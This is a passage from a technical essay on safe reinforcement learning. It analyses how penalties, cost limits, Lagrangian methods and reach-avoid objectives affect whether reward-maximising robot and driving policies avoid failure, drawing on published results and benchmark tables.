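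A penalty for failure can also change which route scores higher. If failing gives a reward of −C, the short route scores 0.855 − 0.095C, which drops below the detour's 0.358 once C is more than about 5.2. That threshold depends on the length of the detour and the odds of failure, so a penalty that works in one building may not work in another.

### Adding up gains and failures

The robot in this example receives the penalty for failure only once, because the episode ends. If it could remain in a failed state and keep receiving the penalty, a penalty might not work at all. *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (Littman, Topcu et al., 2017) gives an example in which the task is to reach a goal without entering a bad state, and the agent has two actions. The first always passes through a bad state for one step before reaching the goal. The second succeeds at the task with probability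 1 − p, but with probability p it leads to a bad state that the agent can never leave. The second action is therefore better for every p below 1.

Littman and colleagues set γ = 0.8, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state. At p = 0.1, any r above 0.16 makes the second action score higher. At p = 0.3, no value of r does, because staying in the bad state forever gives a total penalty of r(1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 5r. A 30 per cent chance of that is an average penalty of 1.5r, while the first action has a certain penalty of r, so increasing r puts the second action further behind.

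The sum measures how much time the agent spends in bad states, but the task depends on whether it enters one at all. Littman and colleagues fix this by adding a memory of past failures to the state, so that only the first visit is penalized. At p = 0.3, a single penalty of more than 0.34 would then be enough.

Rewards from the rest of a trajectory can also outweigh a failure, as they did for trajectory A, which collected 5 points in the failure set. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) looked for this problem in published reward functions for self-driving cars. They compared a car that stays parked with one that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions they could evaluate gave the crashing car the higher undiscounted total. The rewards it earned by driving, or the penalties it avoided by not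 standing still, exceeded the collision penalty.

Knox and colleagues also calculated how often a car could crash before driving scored worse than staying parked. None of the nine reward functions demanded safer driving than their rough estimate for drunk 16- and 17-year-olds in the United States. The strictest would still favour driving with a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as those teenagers. (One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world standards do not apply.)

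The same calculation works for a more recent reward. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arrival, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. If only these rewards count and a parked car gets 0, driving scores higher on average than staying parked as long as the car hits another vehicle on fewer than 71 per cent of trips. If every collision involves a pedestrian or cyclist, the limit is 62.5 per cent. The full reward also includes terms for speed and progress, and the method may have safeguards outside the reward, so these percentages do not describe how the trained car drives.

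A designer can partly prevent a policy from trading safety for reward. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in segments of 3.2 seconds. If the car collides or strays more than half a metre off the drivable area at any point in a segment, a score of −5 replaces everything it earned in that segment, and no later reward counts. Progress within the segment therefore cannot offset the failure. But the policy still maximises an average, so it can score higher by accepting a small chance of −5 if doing so earns enough extra reward the rest of the time.

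### Late failures, rare failures and ambiguous values

Discounting shrinks the penalty for a distant failure, even when the failure is certain. Suppose an action earns 1 now but leads to certain failure k steps later, with a penalty of 10. The alternative earns nothing and stays safe. The risky action has the higher discounted sum whenever 10γᵏ is less than 1, which happens from k = 45 at γ = 0.95 and from k = 230 at γ = 0.99. For a robot that makes 50 decisions per second, those delays are 0.9 and 4.6 seconds. The discounted safety equation has a similar weakness.

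Average costs can hide rare failures, just as average margins can. A policy that incurs a cost of 1 in every episode has the same average cost as one that incurs a cost of 100 in one episode out of a hundred and none in the others. Yet the first policy never completes an episode safely, while the second does in 99 per cent of episodes. The average cost doesn't show this difference, so the probability of a safe episode is a useful separate measure. *SB-TRPO* (2025) reports it alongside reward for tasks in Safety Gymnasium, a widely used collection of simulated robot tasks.

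Training usually averages the score over starting states as well. This does no harm if the program can choose the best action separately in every state, because the best policy is then best from every start. But a neural network shares its parameters between states, so an update that improves the policy in some states can make it worse in others. If an update adds 0.02 to the score from 99 per cent of starts and subtracts 1 from the remaining 1 per cent, the average rises by about 0.01, even though the robot might now crash from those few starts.

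Delay and risk both lower the expected sum, so a single value isn't enough to tell which one lowered it. The long route never fails and has a value of 0.358, the same as a one-step gamble that succeeds with probability 0.377, so no cut-off on this value function could separate the two. Zero has no special meaning either, because adding a point to the reward at every step of an endless task would raise all values by the same amount without changing the best policy.

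A value computed from safety margins has a natural cut-off at zero. For this reason, *TAIL-Safe* (2026), a method for monitoring robot policies trained by imitation, uses the minimum of future safety scores. The paper argues against a discounted sum because a single violation invalidates the whole trajectory. If the learned value is zero or more, the robot can probably complete the task without a violation, judging from the trajectories in its training data.

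### No reason to keep a distance

If a penalty applies only on contact, a path that narrowly misses an obstacle gets the same penalty as one that stays far away. If the reward also penalizes time or distance, the highest-scoring path around the obstacle passes as close to it as possible.

*Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (Hao, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated Franka robot arm. The arm had to reach a goal without hitting two pillars, and the policy could not observe their size or exact position. Policies trained with a penalty only for collisions came within 9.6 mm of the pillars. Hao then added a penalty that started 80 mm from a pillar's surface and grew as the arm approached. Policies trained with both penalties kept a clearance of 47.9 mm, and their paths were about 19 per cent longer.

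Hao trained the policies with pillars of 30 mm radius and tested them with radii of up to 55 mm. At the largest radius, the policies without the proximity penalty reached the goal safely in fewer than 10 per cent of episodes. The policies with the penalty did so in more than 88 per cent of episodes at every radius tested. Making the collision penalty 25 to 50 times larger, instead of adding the proximity penalty, produced a safety margin in only one or two of ten training runs.

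A cumulative objective can favour clearance if the designer adds a proximity penalty, which is an ordinary reward term. The safety objective favours clearance automatically. The reach-avoid payoff favours it only while the safety margin is lower than the target margin. Trajectory B's target margin was already the lower of the two, so more room around the obstacles would not have raised its payoff.

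### A direct comparison

Hsu and colleagues trained networks on both objectives for the particle that moves steadily upwards and can only steer sideways. The first map had three obstacles and a target. For the cumulative objective, the particle received a reward of 1 for each step into the target, a penalty for each step into the failure set, and 0 for every other step. They tried penalties of 0.1 and 1, and ended an episode only when the particle hit the outer boundary, so it could pass through an obstacle and still collect the reward behind it.

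Each network received 400,000 updates. The researchers repeated the training 50 times and tested the policies from 1,281 starting positions. The reach-avoid networks learned nearly the same value for every position from which the particle could reach the centre of the target, and their trajectories kept away from obstacles. The cumulative networks learned a reasonable reach-avoid set only with the penalty of 1. Even then, their trajectories often passed close to the failure set, and their final success rate was lower than the reach-avoid networks'. They also learned much more slowly with the penalty of 0.1.

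Hsu and colleagues then built a second map with two thin obstacles and one target. They trained the cumulative objective under two rules:

- **End:** the episode continues after a collision and stops at the outer boundary, as before.
- **Fail:** the episode also stops when the particle hits an obstacle.

Under the End rule, the policies gave the correct outcome only from positions near the target. The Fail rule helped, especially at the sides of the map, but the particle still hit the obstacles when it started in the central region below them. The reach-avoid policies were correct almost everywhere, with some errors near the upper boundary of the reach-avoid set.

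Hsu and colleagues suggest that the value changes so abruptly at the top of the obstacles that the target's reward spreads poorly to the region underneath. More generally, they argue that the sum of rewards is only a proxy for the task, while the reach-avoid objective encodes it exactly.

The proxy argument fits the End rule better than the Fail rule. Under the Fail rule, a particle that collides before reaching the target earns no reward from it. A policy that maximised the sum exactly would therefore reach the target from every position where this is possible, at any discount factor above zero. The failures in the central region must come from learning rather than from the objective.

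Hsu and colleagues also trained the networks for the two objectives under different conditions. They used a discount factor of γ = 0.95 for the sum and 0.9999 for reach-avoid. At 0.95, a reward 50 steps away keeps only 8 per cent of its value, which makes it harder to learn from. The discount has a different role in each equation, so using the same value for both would not by itself have made the comparison fair. The reach-avoid networks also received margins that changed with the particle's position, while the cumulative networks received a reward of zero on most steps. A comparison with a proximity penalty like Hao's would have helped separate the effect of the objective from that of the extra information.

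The particle has only two state variables and moves without randomness, so the experiment cannot show how either objective handles rare failures or whether the advantage carries over to more complex robots.

### Unconstrained learners on safety benchmarks

Safety benchmarks cover more complicated robots and record reward and safety cost separately. An unconstrained learner maximises only the reward, so its safety cost shows how much unsafe behaviour the reward permits. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, trained soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, on four Safety Gymnasium tasks. They also recorded a person completing the same tasks by keyboard without incurring any safety cost.

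| Task | SAC reward | SAC cost | Human reward | Human cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal 1 | 27.47 | 49.15 | 11.39 | 0 |
| Point Circle 2 | 58.81 | 392.20 | 24.28 | 0 |
| Car Button 1 | 19.49 | 299.27 | 14.11 | 0 |
| Car Push 2 | 1.50 | 245.36 | 7.46 | 0 |

On the first three tasks, SAC earned more reward than the person but was far less safe. On Car Push 2, however, the person earned five times as much reward as SAC without any cost, so a trade-off between safety and high reward cannot explain SAC's unsafe behaviour there. SAC had not learned the task well, and nothing in its objective discouraged it from entering hazards.

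*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) reports both patterns on a newer benchmark with eight tasks at three difficulty levels. It compares proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which ignores costs, with algorithms that try to keep the average cost per episode below 25. PPO met that limit on two tasks at the easiest level, one at the middle level and none at the hardest.

In the easiest version of Point Goal, a simulated robot moves between goals in an arena with hazard zones that it can drive through. PPO earned a reward of 36.6 with a cost of 100.4, while PPO-Lagrangian, a variant with a cost limit, earned 34.3 with a cost of 24.9. In one recorded episode, PPO drove straight through the hazards and reached 33 goals, only two more than another cost-limited algorithm that went around most of them.

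On the easiest version of Point Push, PPO earned barely more reward than a cost-limited algorithm called FOCOPS (64.5 versus 64.3), but its cost was 227.7, compared with 24.4 for FOCOPS. Limiting cost reduced reward much more in Humanoid Velocity, where a walking robot earns reward for moving forward but must obey a speed limit. There, PPO earned about 5,376 at a cost of 1,153, while PPO-Lagrangian earned 2,443 at a cost of 12.

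Whether a policy is safe can depend on the algorithm used to train it, even when the reward stays the same. In the easiest version of Humanoid Height, where a robot must move forward under a low ceiling, PPO stayed within the cost limit but unconstrained SAC exceeded it.

Tomilin and colleagues deliberately gave these benchmarks conflicting rewards and costs, so the results show what can happen when the two conflict, not how often they do in practice. The cost limit is also much looser than a reach-avoid requirement. A policy with an average cost of 24.9 counts as safe in *CRAX*, even though it may enter a hazard in every episode.

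## Can penalties or cost limits make a reward-maximising policy safe?

An obvious way to stop a policy from trading safety for reward is to penalise failure more heavily. In a deterministic system, under fairly mild conditions, a large enough finite penalty guarantees that the highest-scoring policy avoids failure wherever it can. This guarantee no longer holds when every action carries some risk, or when a neural network has to learn the values. A cost limit removes the need to guess the penalty, but the usual kind applies only to the average cost, so individual trajectories can still end in failure.

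### How large the penalty must be

In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani and colleagues assume that the system is deterministic, that failure ends the trajectory, and that a system outside the viability kernel fails within at most T steps. They prove that, for any penalty above some finite threshold p*, every policy that maximises the penalised sum avoids failure from every state in the kernel and earns as much reward as the best safe policy. Raising the penalty further does not reduce this reward, because a policy that never fails never incurs the penalty.

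In discrete time, the threshold is

p* = [M(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ) + (e − k)/γ − v] / γᵀ

The formula compares the most attractive way to fail with the least attractive way to stay safe:

- **M(1 − γᵀ⁺¹)/(1 − γ)** is the most that the system can collect between leaving the kernel and failing, where M is the highest reward per step outside the kernel.
- **(e − k)/γ** is the immediate gain from leaving. Here e is the highest reward for an action that does not keep the system in the kernel, and k is the lowest reward for an action that does.
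- **v** is the value of the best safe policy from the worst state in the kernel. The lower it is, the less the system loses by failing.
- **Dividing by γᵀ** makes up for discounting, since the penalty may arrive T steps late.

For T = 50, the factor 1/γᵀ is about 13 at γ = 0.95 and 194 at γ = 0.9. The table gives the full threshold for two simple reward functions. In the column "0 and 1", actions that keep the system in the kernel earn 0 and all other actions earn 1. In the column "−1 and 0", they earn −1 and 0 respectively.

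| γ | 1/γ⁵⁰ | Threshold, 0 and 1 | Threshold, −1 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 194 | 2,147 | 2,156 |
| 0.95 | 13 | 255 | 274 |
| 0.99 | 1.7 | 68 | 167 |
| 0.999 | 1.05 | 53 | 1,052 |

A discount factor closer to 1 usually lowers the threshold, but not if staying safe earns a negative reward at every step. In the last column, staying safe forever is worth −100 at γ = 0.99 and −1,000 at γ = 0.999, and failure stops those negative rewards. The robot arm that learned to collide immediately to escape its acceleration penalties had the same incentive.

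Massiani and colleagues also calculated thresholds for a simplified satellite with a thruster that pushes it towards or away from a planet. The satellite fails if it crashes or drifts out of radio range, and its task is to settle at a distance of 10. The discount factor is 0.6. If the satellite earns a reward of 1 only when it is at rest at that distance, any positive penalty is enough, because no trajectory that is bound to fail can earn the reward. If it earns 1 at any speed whenever its distance is between 9 and 11, the threshold is 111, because a satellite moving too fast to avoid failure can still collect rewards as it passes through that range. Another reward function, which deducted reward for high speed and thruster use, required a penalty of 136.

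Because T appears in an exponent, penalising failure early helps. Massiani and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that can drive off a shelf. If the penalty applies when the robot hits the floor, the threshold grows exponentially with the duration of the fall. Penalising the robot for crossing the edge avoids this delay.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) contains a similar result for a system that stays in its failed state and receives a penalty C at every step. If rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and H is the longest possible time to failure, C must exceed (r_max − r_min)/γᴴ − r_max. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.95 and H = 50, that is about 12 per step. The discounted total over an unlimited future is 12/(1 − 0.95) = 240, close to the 255 in the table.

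These formulas are more useful as guidance than for calculating an exact penalty. A designer who knew the viability kernel and the longest time to failure could calculate it, but would also know most of what is needed to keep the system safe without a penalty.

### When every action carries some risk

The theorem applies only if some policy can avoid failure with certainty. If a gust of wind can always push a drone into a wall, no such policy exists, and the viability kernel is empty. Every policy then incurs the penalty some of the time, so the size of the penalty keeps affecting which policy scores highest. Massiani and colleagues expect penalties to reduce performance in such systems and suggest limiting the risk of failure instead.

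Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, instead call a policy safe if it makes failure as unlikely as possible, and work out the penalty that this requires. For the robot choosing between a short, risky route and a safe 20-step one, suppose that each step of the long route gives a reward of −1, the short route gives 0 unless the robot fails, and there is no discounting. The long route earns 20 less but lowers the risk of failure by 0.1, so it scores higher only if the penalty for failure exceeds 20/0.1 = 200.

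Their general threshold has the same form. It is the difference between the highest and lowest reward, multiplied by D/C:

- **D, the diameter,** is the largest average number of steps that an episode can last, over all starting states and all policies that eventually finish.
- **C, the controllability,** measures how much the choice of policy affects the risk. For each pair of policies, we find the starting state where their failure probabilities differ most. C is the smallest of these differences over all pairs.

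If the long route lowered the risk by only 0.001, the threshold would be 20,000. Read literally, the definition also makes C zero and the threshold infinite whenever two different policies are equally safe from every state.

The theorem's further claim, that any smaller penalty makes the best policy unsafe whatever the rewards, is too strong. If the robot earns 1 on arrival and 0 on every other step, the long route has the higher undiscounted score even with no penalty. The threshold is large enough for the worst reward function in the given range, and a particular task may need a much smaller penalty.

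A learning program does not know D or C, so the algorithm in *ROSARL* uses the gap between the lowest and highest values it has estimated so far, which amounts to setting C to 1. Nangue Tasse and colleagues tried fixed penalties of up to 5 in a small grid world where random actions replaced a quarter of the robot's own. Large penalties lengthened training, and small ones led to more failures.

Risk can also come from randomness in the policy itself. Soft actor-critic adds a bonus, weighted by a temperature α, for entropy, which measures how random the policy's choices are. The best policy then chooses each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the action's value, so the probability is never zero. In *Viability of Future Actions*, Massiani and colleagues show that no finite penalty makes such a policy perfectly safe.

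If a safe action's value is 5 higher than an unsafe one's, a policy with temperature α = 1 still picks the unsafe action 0.7 per cent of the time. A robot that makes 50 decisions per second would do this about once every three seconds. At α = 2, the share is 7.6 per cent, so a higher temperature needs a higher penalty. However, once the penalty exceeds a finite threshold, the most likely action in each state of the kernel is safe. A designer can therefore train a random policy and deploy only its most likely actions.

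The entropy bonus can make the deployed policy more robust. Fewer actions are safe near a failure, so the policy can vary its choices less there and earns a smaller bonus. The bonus therefore rewards the policy for keeping its distance from failure, which a penalty applied only at failure does not do. Massiani and colleagues trained a pendulum to lean towards an angle that its motor was too weak to hold. At higher temperatures, it stayed closer to upright and withstood more noise in its actions. But a hopping robot trained with a penalty of 500 hopped more slowly at higher temperatures and sometimes learned to stand still.

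### Large penalties in training

Both theorems by Massiani and colleagues concern exact values. A neural network shares parameters across states, so a large negative value outside the kernel can distort the estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is always enough for a learned policy. They warn that a very large penalty can hamper exploration and make the problem numerically ill-conditioned, so that small errors have large effects. With a penalty of 2,147 and rewards of at most 1 per step, a 1 per cent error in the predicted penalty is larger than the total reward from 21 steps.

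In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues compared penalties with constrained training on a simulated humanoid robot that had to imitate a squat without lowering its base below 0.4 metres. PPO with a well-chosen penalty roughly matched their constrained method in both safety and performance. But the right penalty weight depended heavily on the task, and they found no clear way to choose it in advance. In a drone task, PPO gained reward at the expense of safety, and larger penalties made its training unstable. Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that more careful tuning might have helped.

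The usable range of penalty weights varies between tasks. *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplied the safety cost by fixed weights between 0.3 and 1,000 to find the largest weight at which the policy still earned more than 75 per cent of the reward it earned without a penalty. That weight was 1 in a simple navigation task called DarkRoom, 10 for a simulated car and a two-legged runner, and 30 for a point robot and a four-legged walker. A weight of 30 would therefore have been too high in three of the five tasks.

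### Letting the algorithm set the penalty

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) separates safety from reward by giving each step a cost c as well as a reward r. For example, every step in a hazard might have a cost of 1. The problem is to find a policy π that maximises the average total reward J(π) while keeping the average total cost K(π) at or below a limit d. The designer has to choose how much cost is acceptable, which is often easier than choosing how much reward to subtract for a failure.

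The most common way to solve a CMDP is to combine the reward and the limit in one expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ[K(π) − d]

The multiplier λ is never negative and acts as a price per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λd is the same for every policy. If rewards and costs have the same discount factor, maximising L is then an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with the reward r − λc. The algorithm searches for the right price by repeating three steps:

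1. It improves the policy for the reward r − λc.
2. It runs the policy and estimates its average cost K.
3. It changes λ to max{0, λ + α(K − d)}, where α is a step size.

Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the step size α is 0.01 and the multiplier λ is 1. An average cost of 45 raises λ to 1.2, while one of 15 lowers it to 0.9. The multiplier therefore acts as a penalty that rises when the policy's average cost is above the limit and falls when it is below.

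PPO-Lagrangian, from 2019, applies this scheme to PPO. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), from 2017, instead estimates at each update how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then takes the step with the highest estimated reward within the cost limit. Both became standard baselines. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists more than 20 algorithms for limiting expected cost.

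The Lagrange multiplier often oscillates. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to delay. The multiplier keeps rising while the cost is above the limit, so it is too high by the time the policy is safe, and further training makes the policy overcautious. The multiplier then falls until violations return.

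Some researchers treat this as a control problem. The PID-Lagrangian method also accounts for the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) goes further with a controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them, and reports smaller oscillations.

A large enough fixed penalty on the excess K − d can remove the need to search for λ. *Reinforcement Learning based Constrained Optimal Control* (2025) notes that one such method, penalised PPO, solves the original problem exactly if its penalty factor exceeds the largest Lagrange multiplier. The designer does not know that multiplier beforehand, and choosing a very large factor to be sure of exceeding it brings back the numerical instability.

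### What a limit on the average permits

If a crash costs 100, nothing else has a cost, and the limit is 25, a policy can crash in a quarter of its episodes and still satisfy the CMDP's constraint. If these crashes allow a higher reward, the best policy for the CMDP includes them.

Guarantees for CMDP algorithms have the same limitation. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, with high probability, every policy the algorithm runs during training meets the cost limit. The probability is over the learning process, and the limit applies to each policy's average cost, so a single trajectory can still exceed it.

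Discounting makes a cost limit easier to meet because it shrinks late costs, just as it shrinks late penalties. At γ = 0.99, a policy that crashes after 200 steps in every episode has an average discounted cost of 13.4, so it meets a limit of 25.

A lower limit reduces the risk. With no discounting and a cost of 100 per crash, a limit of 1 allows crashes in at most 1 per cent of episodes. Mestres and colleagues use a more general version of this argument, in which each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The probability that an episode contains an unsafe step cannot exceed the average number of unsafe steps per episode, so limiting that average to 0.01 makes at least 99 per cent of episodes safe.

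Meeting the 99 per cent requirement does not guarantee meeting the cost limit. A policy that fails in 1 per cent of episodes, but spends 100 steps in the failure set each time, averages 1 unsafe step per episode, which is 100 times the limit. Limiting the average number of unsafe steps is therefore a cautious substitute for limiting the probability of failure.

Mestres and colleagues trained their robots with a discounted cost per step. A cost that depended only on whether the whole episode was safe tended to stall learning, perhaps because the signal was too sparse. Discounting improved results but weakens the safety guarantee. By their formula, for a 500-step episode with γ = 0.99, a limit meant to keep the failure probability below 1 per cent guarantees only that it is below about 30 per cent. They report that their policies were safer in practice than guaranteed.

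A limit of zero would rule out failure, since costs are never negative. Massiani and colleagues point out that this case amounts to an unconstrained problem inside the viability kernel, which is why a large fixed penalty can solve it. A zero limit is harder for a Lagrangian algorithm to handle, because K − d is never negative when d is zero, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. If every action carries some risk, no policy meets the limit.

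A small positive limit causes a different problem, which Massiani and colleagues demonstrate with two states, one safe and one failed. The agent starts in the safe state and can stay there for a reward of 0 or move to the failed state for a reward of 1. The discount factor is 0.1 and the limit on discounted risk is 0.01. We treat this as a single decision, where θ is the probability that the agent chooses to fail.

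The reward arrives one step later, so its expected value is 0.1θ. The discounted risk is also 0.1θ, so θ must be at most 0.1 to keep the risk at or below 0.01. The best policy within this limit fails 10 per cent of the time.

Now replace the limit with a penalty p, which arrives one step after the reward. The score is

0.1θ − 0.01pθ = 0.1θ(1 − 0.1p)

If p is below 10, the score is highest at θ = 1, where failure is certain. If p is above 10, it is highest at θ = 0. Only p = 10 allows the correct answer of θ = 0.1, but every θ then scores zero, so a policy that always fails scores the same as one that never fails.

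This is consistent with the duality theorem behind Lagrangian methods, which guarantees only that, with the right multiplier, the correct policy is among those with the highest score. An algorithm may still find a different policy with the same score. The best policy for a CMDP often has to choose at random between a safe action and a more rewarding, unsafe one, and the multiplier can make that mixture optimal only by giving both actions the same value.

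In the example, if the multiplier hovers around 10, training may alternate between a policy that always fails and one that never does. Their average could meet the limit even if the final policy does not. *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization* (2026) therefore includes a guarantee for the final policy. In tests on a simulated cart and pole, the paper's penalty method met the constraints more consistently over the last 500 rounds of training than a method that adjusted a multiplier.

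### Limits on every trajectory

A limit on the average is still appropriate for harms that are tolerable in small amounts and matter only in total. If a delivery company cares about its yearly tyre wear or fuel bill, for example, an expensive trip matters less when the others are cheap.

Some cumulative costs must stay within their limit on every trajectory, not just on average. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. A cumulative cost makes sense here because energy use adds up over the trip. Suppose the battery holds 75 kilowatt-hours and the car uses 50 on half of its trips and 90 on the other half. The average of 70 is within the limit, but the car is stranded on half of them.

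Wachi and colleagues compare seven ways to formulate a safety constraint. The table applies four of them to two policies. Policy A crashes in a quarter of its episodes, and each crash has a cost of 100. Policy B never crashes but spends 20 steps of every episode in a hazard, at a cost of 1 per step. The failure set includes both crashes and hazards, and costs are undiscounted.

| Type of limit | Requirement | A | B |
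|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cumulative | Average total cost at most 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| Chance | Failure set entered in at most 1% of episodes | Violates it | Violates it |
| Almost-sure cumulative | Total cost at most 25, with probability 1 | Violates it | Meets it |
| Almost-sure state-wise | No cost at any step, with probability 1 | Violates it | Violates it |

Only the chance and state-wise limits express a failure set that the system should not enter. Wachi and colleagues note that almost-sure limits usually make a policy safer but reduce its reward. Algorithms for cumulative limits are usually designed to be safe once training has converged, whereas *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) deals with almost-sure limits that must also hold during training. Such limits matter in applications like planetary exploration, where a robot must avoid fatal mistakes even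 while it is learning.

To keep every trajectory within a cumulative cost limit, a policy must account for the cost already incurred. A robot with 15 units of its cost budget left may cross a hazard that a robot in the same place with 1 unit left must go around. Sauté RL (2022) therefore adds the remaining budget to the state and changes the reward once the budget is gone. The cumulative limit then becomes a requirement that the cost of each step not exceed the remaining budget.

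*Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) criticises Sauté RL because almost-sure constraints can cause problems for methods based on Bellman equations. If every action carries some risk of exceeding the budget, an infinite penalty gives every policy a value of minus infinity, so the algorithm cannot distinguish a small risk from a large one. A finite penalty avoids this, but the designer still has to decide how large to make it. Limits that must hold at every step are also computationally hard to handle in general. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites hardness results by McMahan and Zhu from 2024, along with algorithms that find approximate solutions.

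A budget can also limit a policy's actions while it runs. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a mechanism that uses the remaining budget and time to set a maximum cost for the next action, and replaces any proposed action that exceeds it. This prevents isolated high-cost actions that a limit on the average cost would allow. But checking only the next action's cost can come too late, as with the car that can no longer brake before the wall.

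*ProSh* (2025) combines a budget in the state with a shield that corrects the policy's choices. It guarantees a limit on expected cost, but that limit depends on how accurately the program has learned to predict the cost. If the largest prediction error is Δ, the guaranteed limit rises from d to d + 2Δ + Δ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.1 raises a limit of 25 to 35.2.

### Limits in every state

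A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. Zhang and colleagues argue that this tends to make a policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in dangerous ones. They set a separate constraint for each starting state and train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(s) for each one.

Their constraint uses F(s), the discounted number of unsafe steps that follow from state s. In a deterministic system, F(s) is zero exactly when the policy stays safe from s. The update is

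λ(s) ← max{0, λ(s) + ρF(s)}

where ρ is a positive weight. The network learns to match this target in the same way that it would learn from labelled examples. Zhang and colleagues also add a penalty on the square of the violation, which responds at once while the multipliers are still adjusting.

On eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, the method balanced reward and cost best overall among the algorithms compared, with smaller oscillations than an earlier multiplier network. The learned multipliers also reflected braking distance. In a navigation task, the area of high multipliers around an obstacle grew with the robot's speed.

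The proof that this method finds the best safe policy assumes exact function approximation. It also assumes that reward is concave in the policy and F is convex, which is not generally true in reinforcement learning. In the experiments, Zhang and colleagues relaxed the constraint from F(s) ≤ 0 to F(s) ≤ 0.1 to avoid overly conservative policies. Without this tolerance, the multipliers could never fall, since F is never negative. But at their discount factor of 0.99, a tolerance of 0.1 permits an unsafe step if it is at least 230 steps away.

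Other recent methods also replace or supplement the cumulative limit. *Safe Score Matching* (2026) requires a deterministic system to satisfy its constraint at every step, and uses Hamilton-Jacobi reachability to assess whether a policy will do so. *MDPO* (2026), a method for robot hands, keeps a cumulative limit and adds a limit on the highest cost along the trajectory.

The limit on the highest cost can make the limit on cumulative cost redundant. If the highest cost in each trajectory averages at most 0.25, the average cost of each step is also at most 0.25, so at γ = 0.99 the average discounted total cannot exceed 0.25/(1 − 0.99) = 25. However, because the limit applies to an average over trajectories, a policy could satisfy it and still have a crash costing 100 in one episode out of 400.

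## Can a reach-avoid task be rewritten as a reward?

Published results give different answers to this question because they make different assumptions. In *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis*, Hoshino and Nakahira prove that a reach-avoid probability equals an expected sum of undiscounted rewards up to a deadline. In *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning*, Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) prove that no general translation of such goals into discounted rewards always preserves the best policy when there is no deadline and the designer does not know the transition probabilities.

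### A sum that equals a probability

Suppose a system has N steps to reach its target. We make the system stop permanently once it enters the target set or the failure set, and we add the number of remaining steps to its state. The reward is 1 when the system first reaches the target and 0 at every other step, with no discount.

The total reward for a trajectory is 1 if it reaches the target in time without failing first, and 0 otherwise. The expected value of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is the probability that it is 1, so the expected total reward equals the reach-avoid probability.

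Write P(s, n) for the highest probability of success from state s with n steps left. It satisfies:

- P(s, n) = 1 if s is in the target set
- P(s, n) = 0 if s is in the failure set, or if n = 0 and s is not in the target set
- P(s, n) = max over a of the average of P(s′, n − 1) in all other cases

The last line is the ordinary cumulative Bellman equation with γ = 1 and no reward before arrival. It needs no discount because the horizon is bounded, so the values can be computed by backward induction from n = 0.

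The robot with a risky 1-step route and a safe 20-step route shows why the state must include the time. With 20 or more steps left, the robot should take the long route, for a value of 1. With 19 or fewer, it should take the short route, for a value of 0.9. A policy that doesn't depend on the time can't make both choices from the same place.

Hoshino and Nakahira start from a formula that computes a product for each possible arrival time. Each product has one factor for every step so far, which is 0 if the state is in the failure set and 1 otherwise, and a final factor, which is 1 if the state is in the target and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the largest product, which is 1 for a successful trajectory and 0 for any other. Standard reinforcement learning programs are designed for rewards that add up, so they cannot use this formula directly.

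Hoshino and Nakahira's version of the sum gives the reward of 1 at the deadline if the system is in the target by then, which leaves the total unchanged. For the avoid task, the system instead stops only in the failure set, and it earns 1 if it is still outside that set at the deadline. This reward cannot come earlier, because the system could still fail until the last step.

The timing of the reward matters under discounting. If all rewards come at the deadline N, discounting multiplies every policy's score from a given start by the same factor, γᴺ, so their ranking doesn't change. If the reward comes on arrival, arriving at step k scores γᵏ. At γ = 0.99, a policy certain to arrive after 200 steps then scores 0.134, less than one that tries to arrive in one step and succeeds 14 per cent of the time. Hoshino and Nakahira note that, in practice, programs can end the episode when the system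 enters either the target set or the unsafe set. The reward then comes on arrival, so the expected sum equals the reach-avoid probability only at γ = 1. Using γ = 1 is safe here because no trajectory's total reward can exceed 1.

### What goes wrong with a discount

Alur and colleagues give a counterexample for reachability, the task of eventually reaching a target, with no deadline. A reach-avoid task becomes a reachability task if the system can never leave the failure set, so the same problem affects both.

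The agent in the example has two actions. It can gamble, which takes it to the target with probability p and otherwise leaves it stuck forever. Or it can enter a waiting room, where each step takes it to the target with probability q. For any q above zero, an agent in the waiting room eventually reaches the target with probability 1, so waiting is the better choice for every p below 1.

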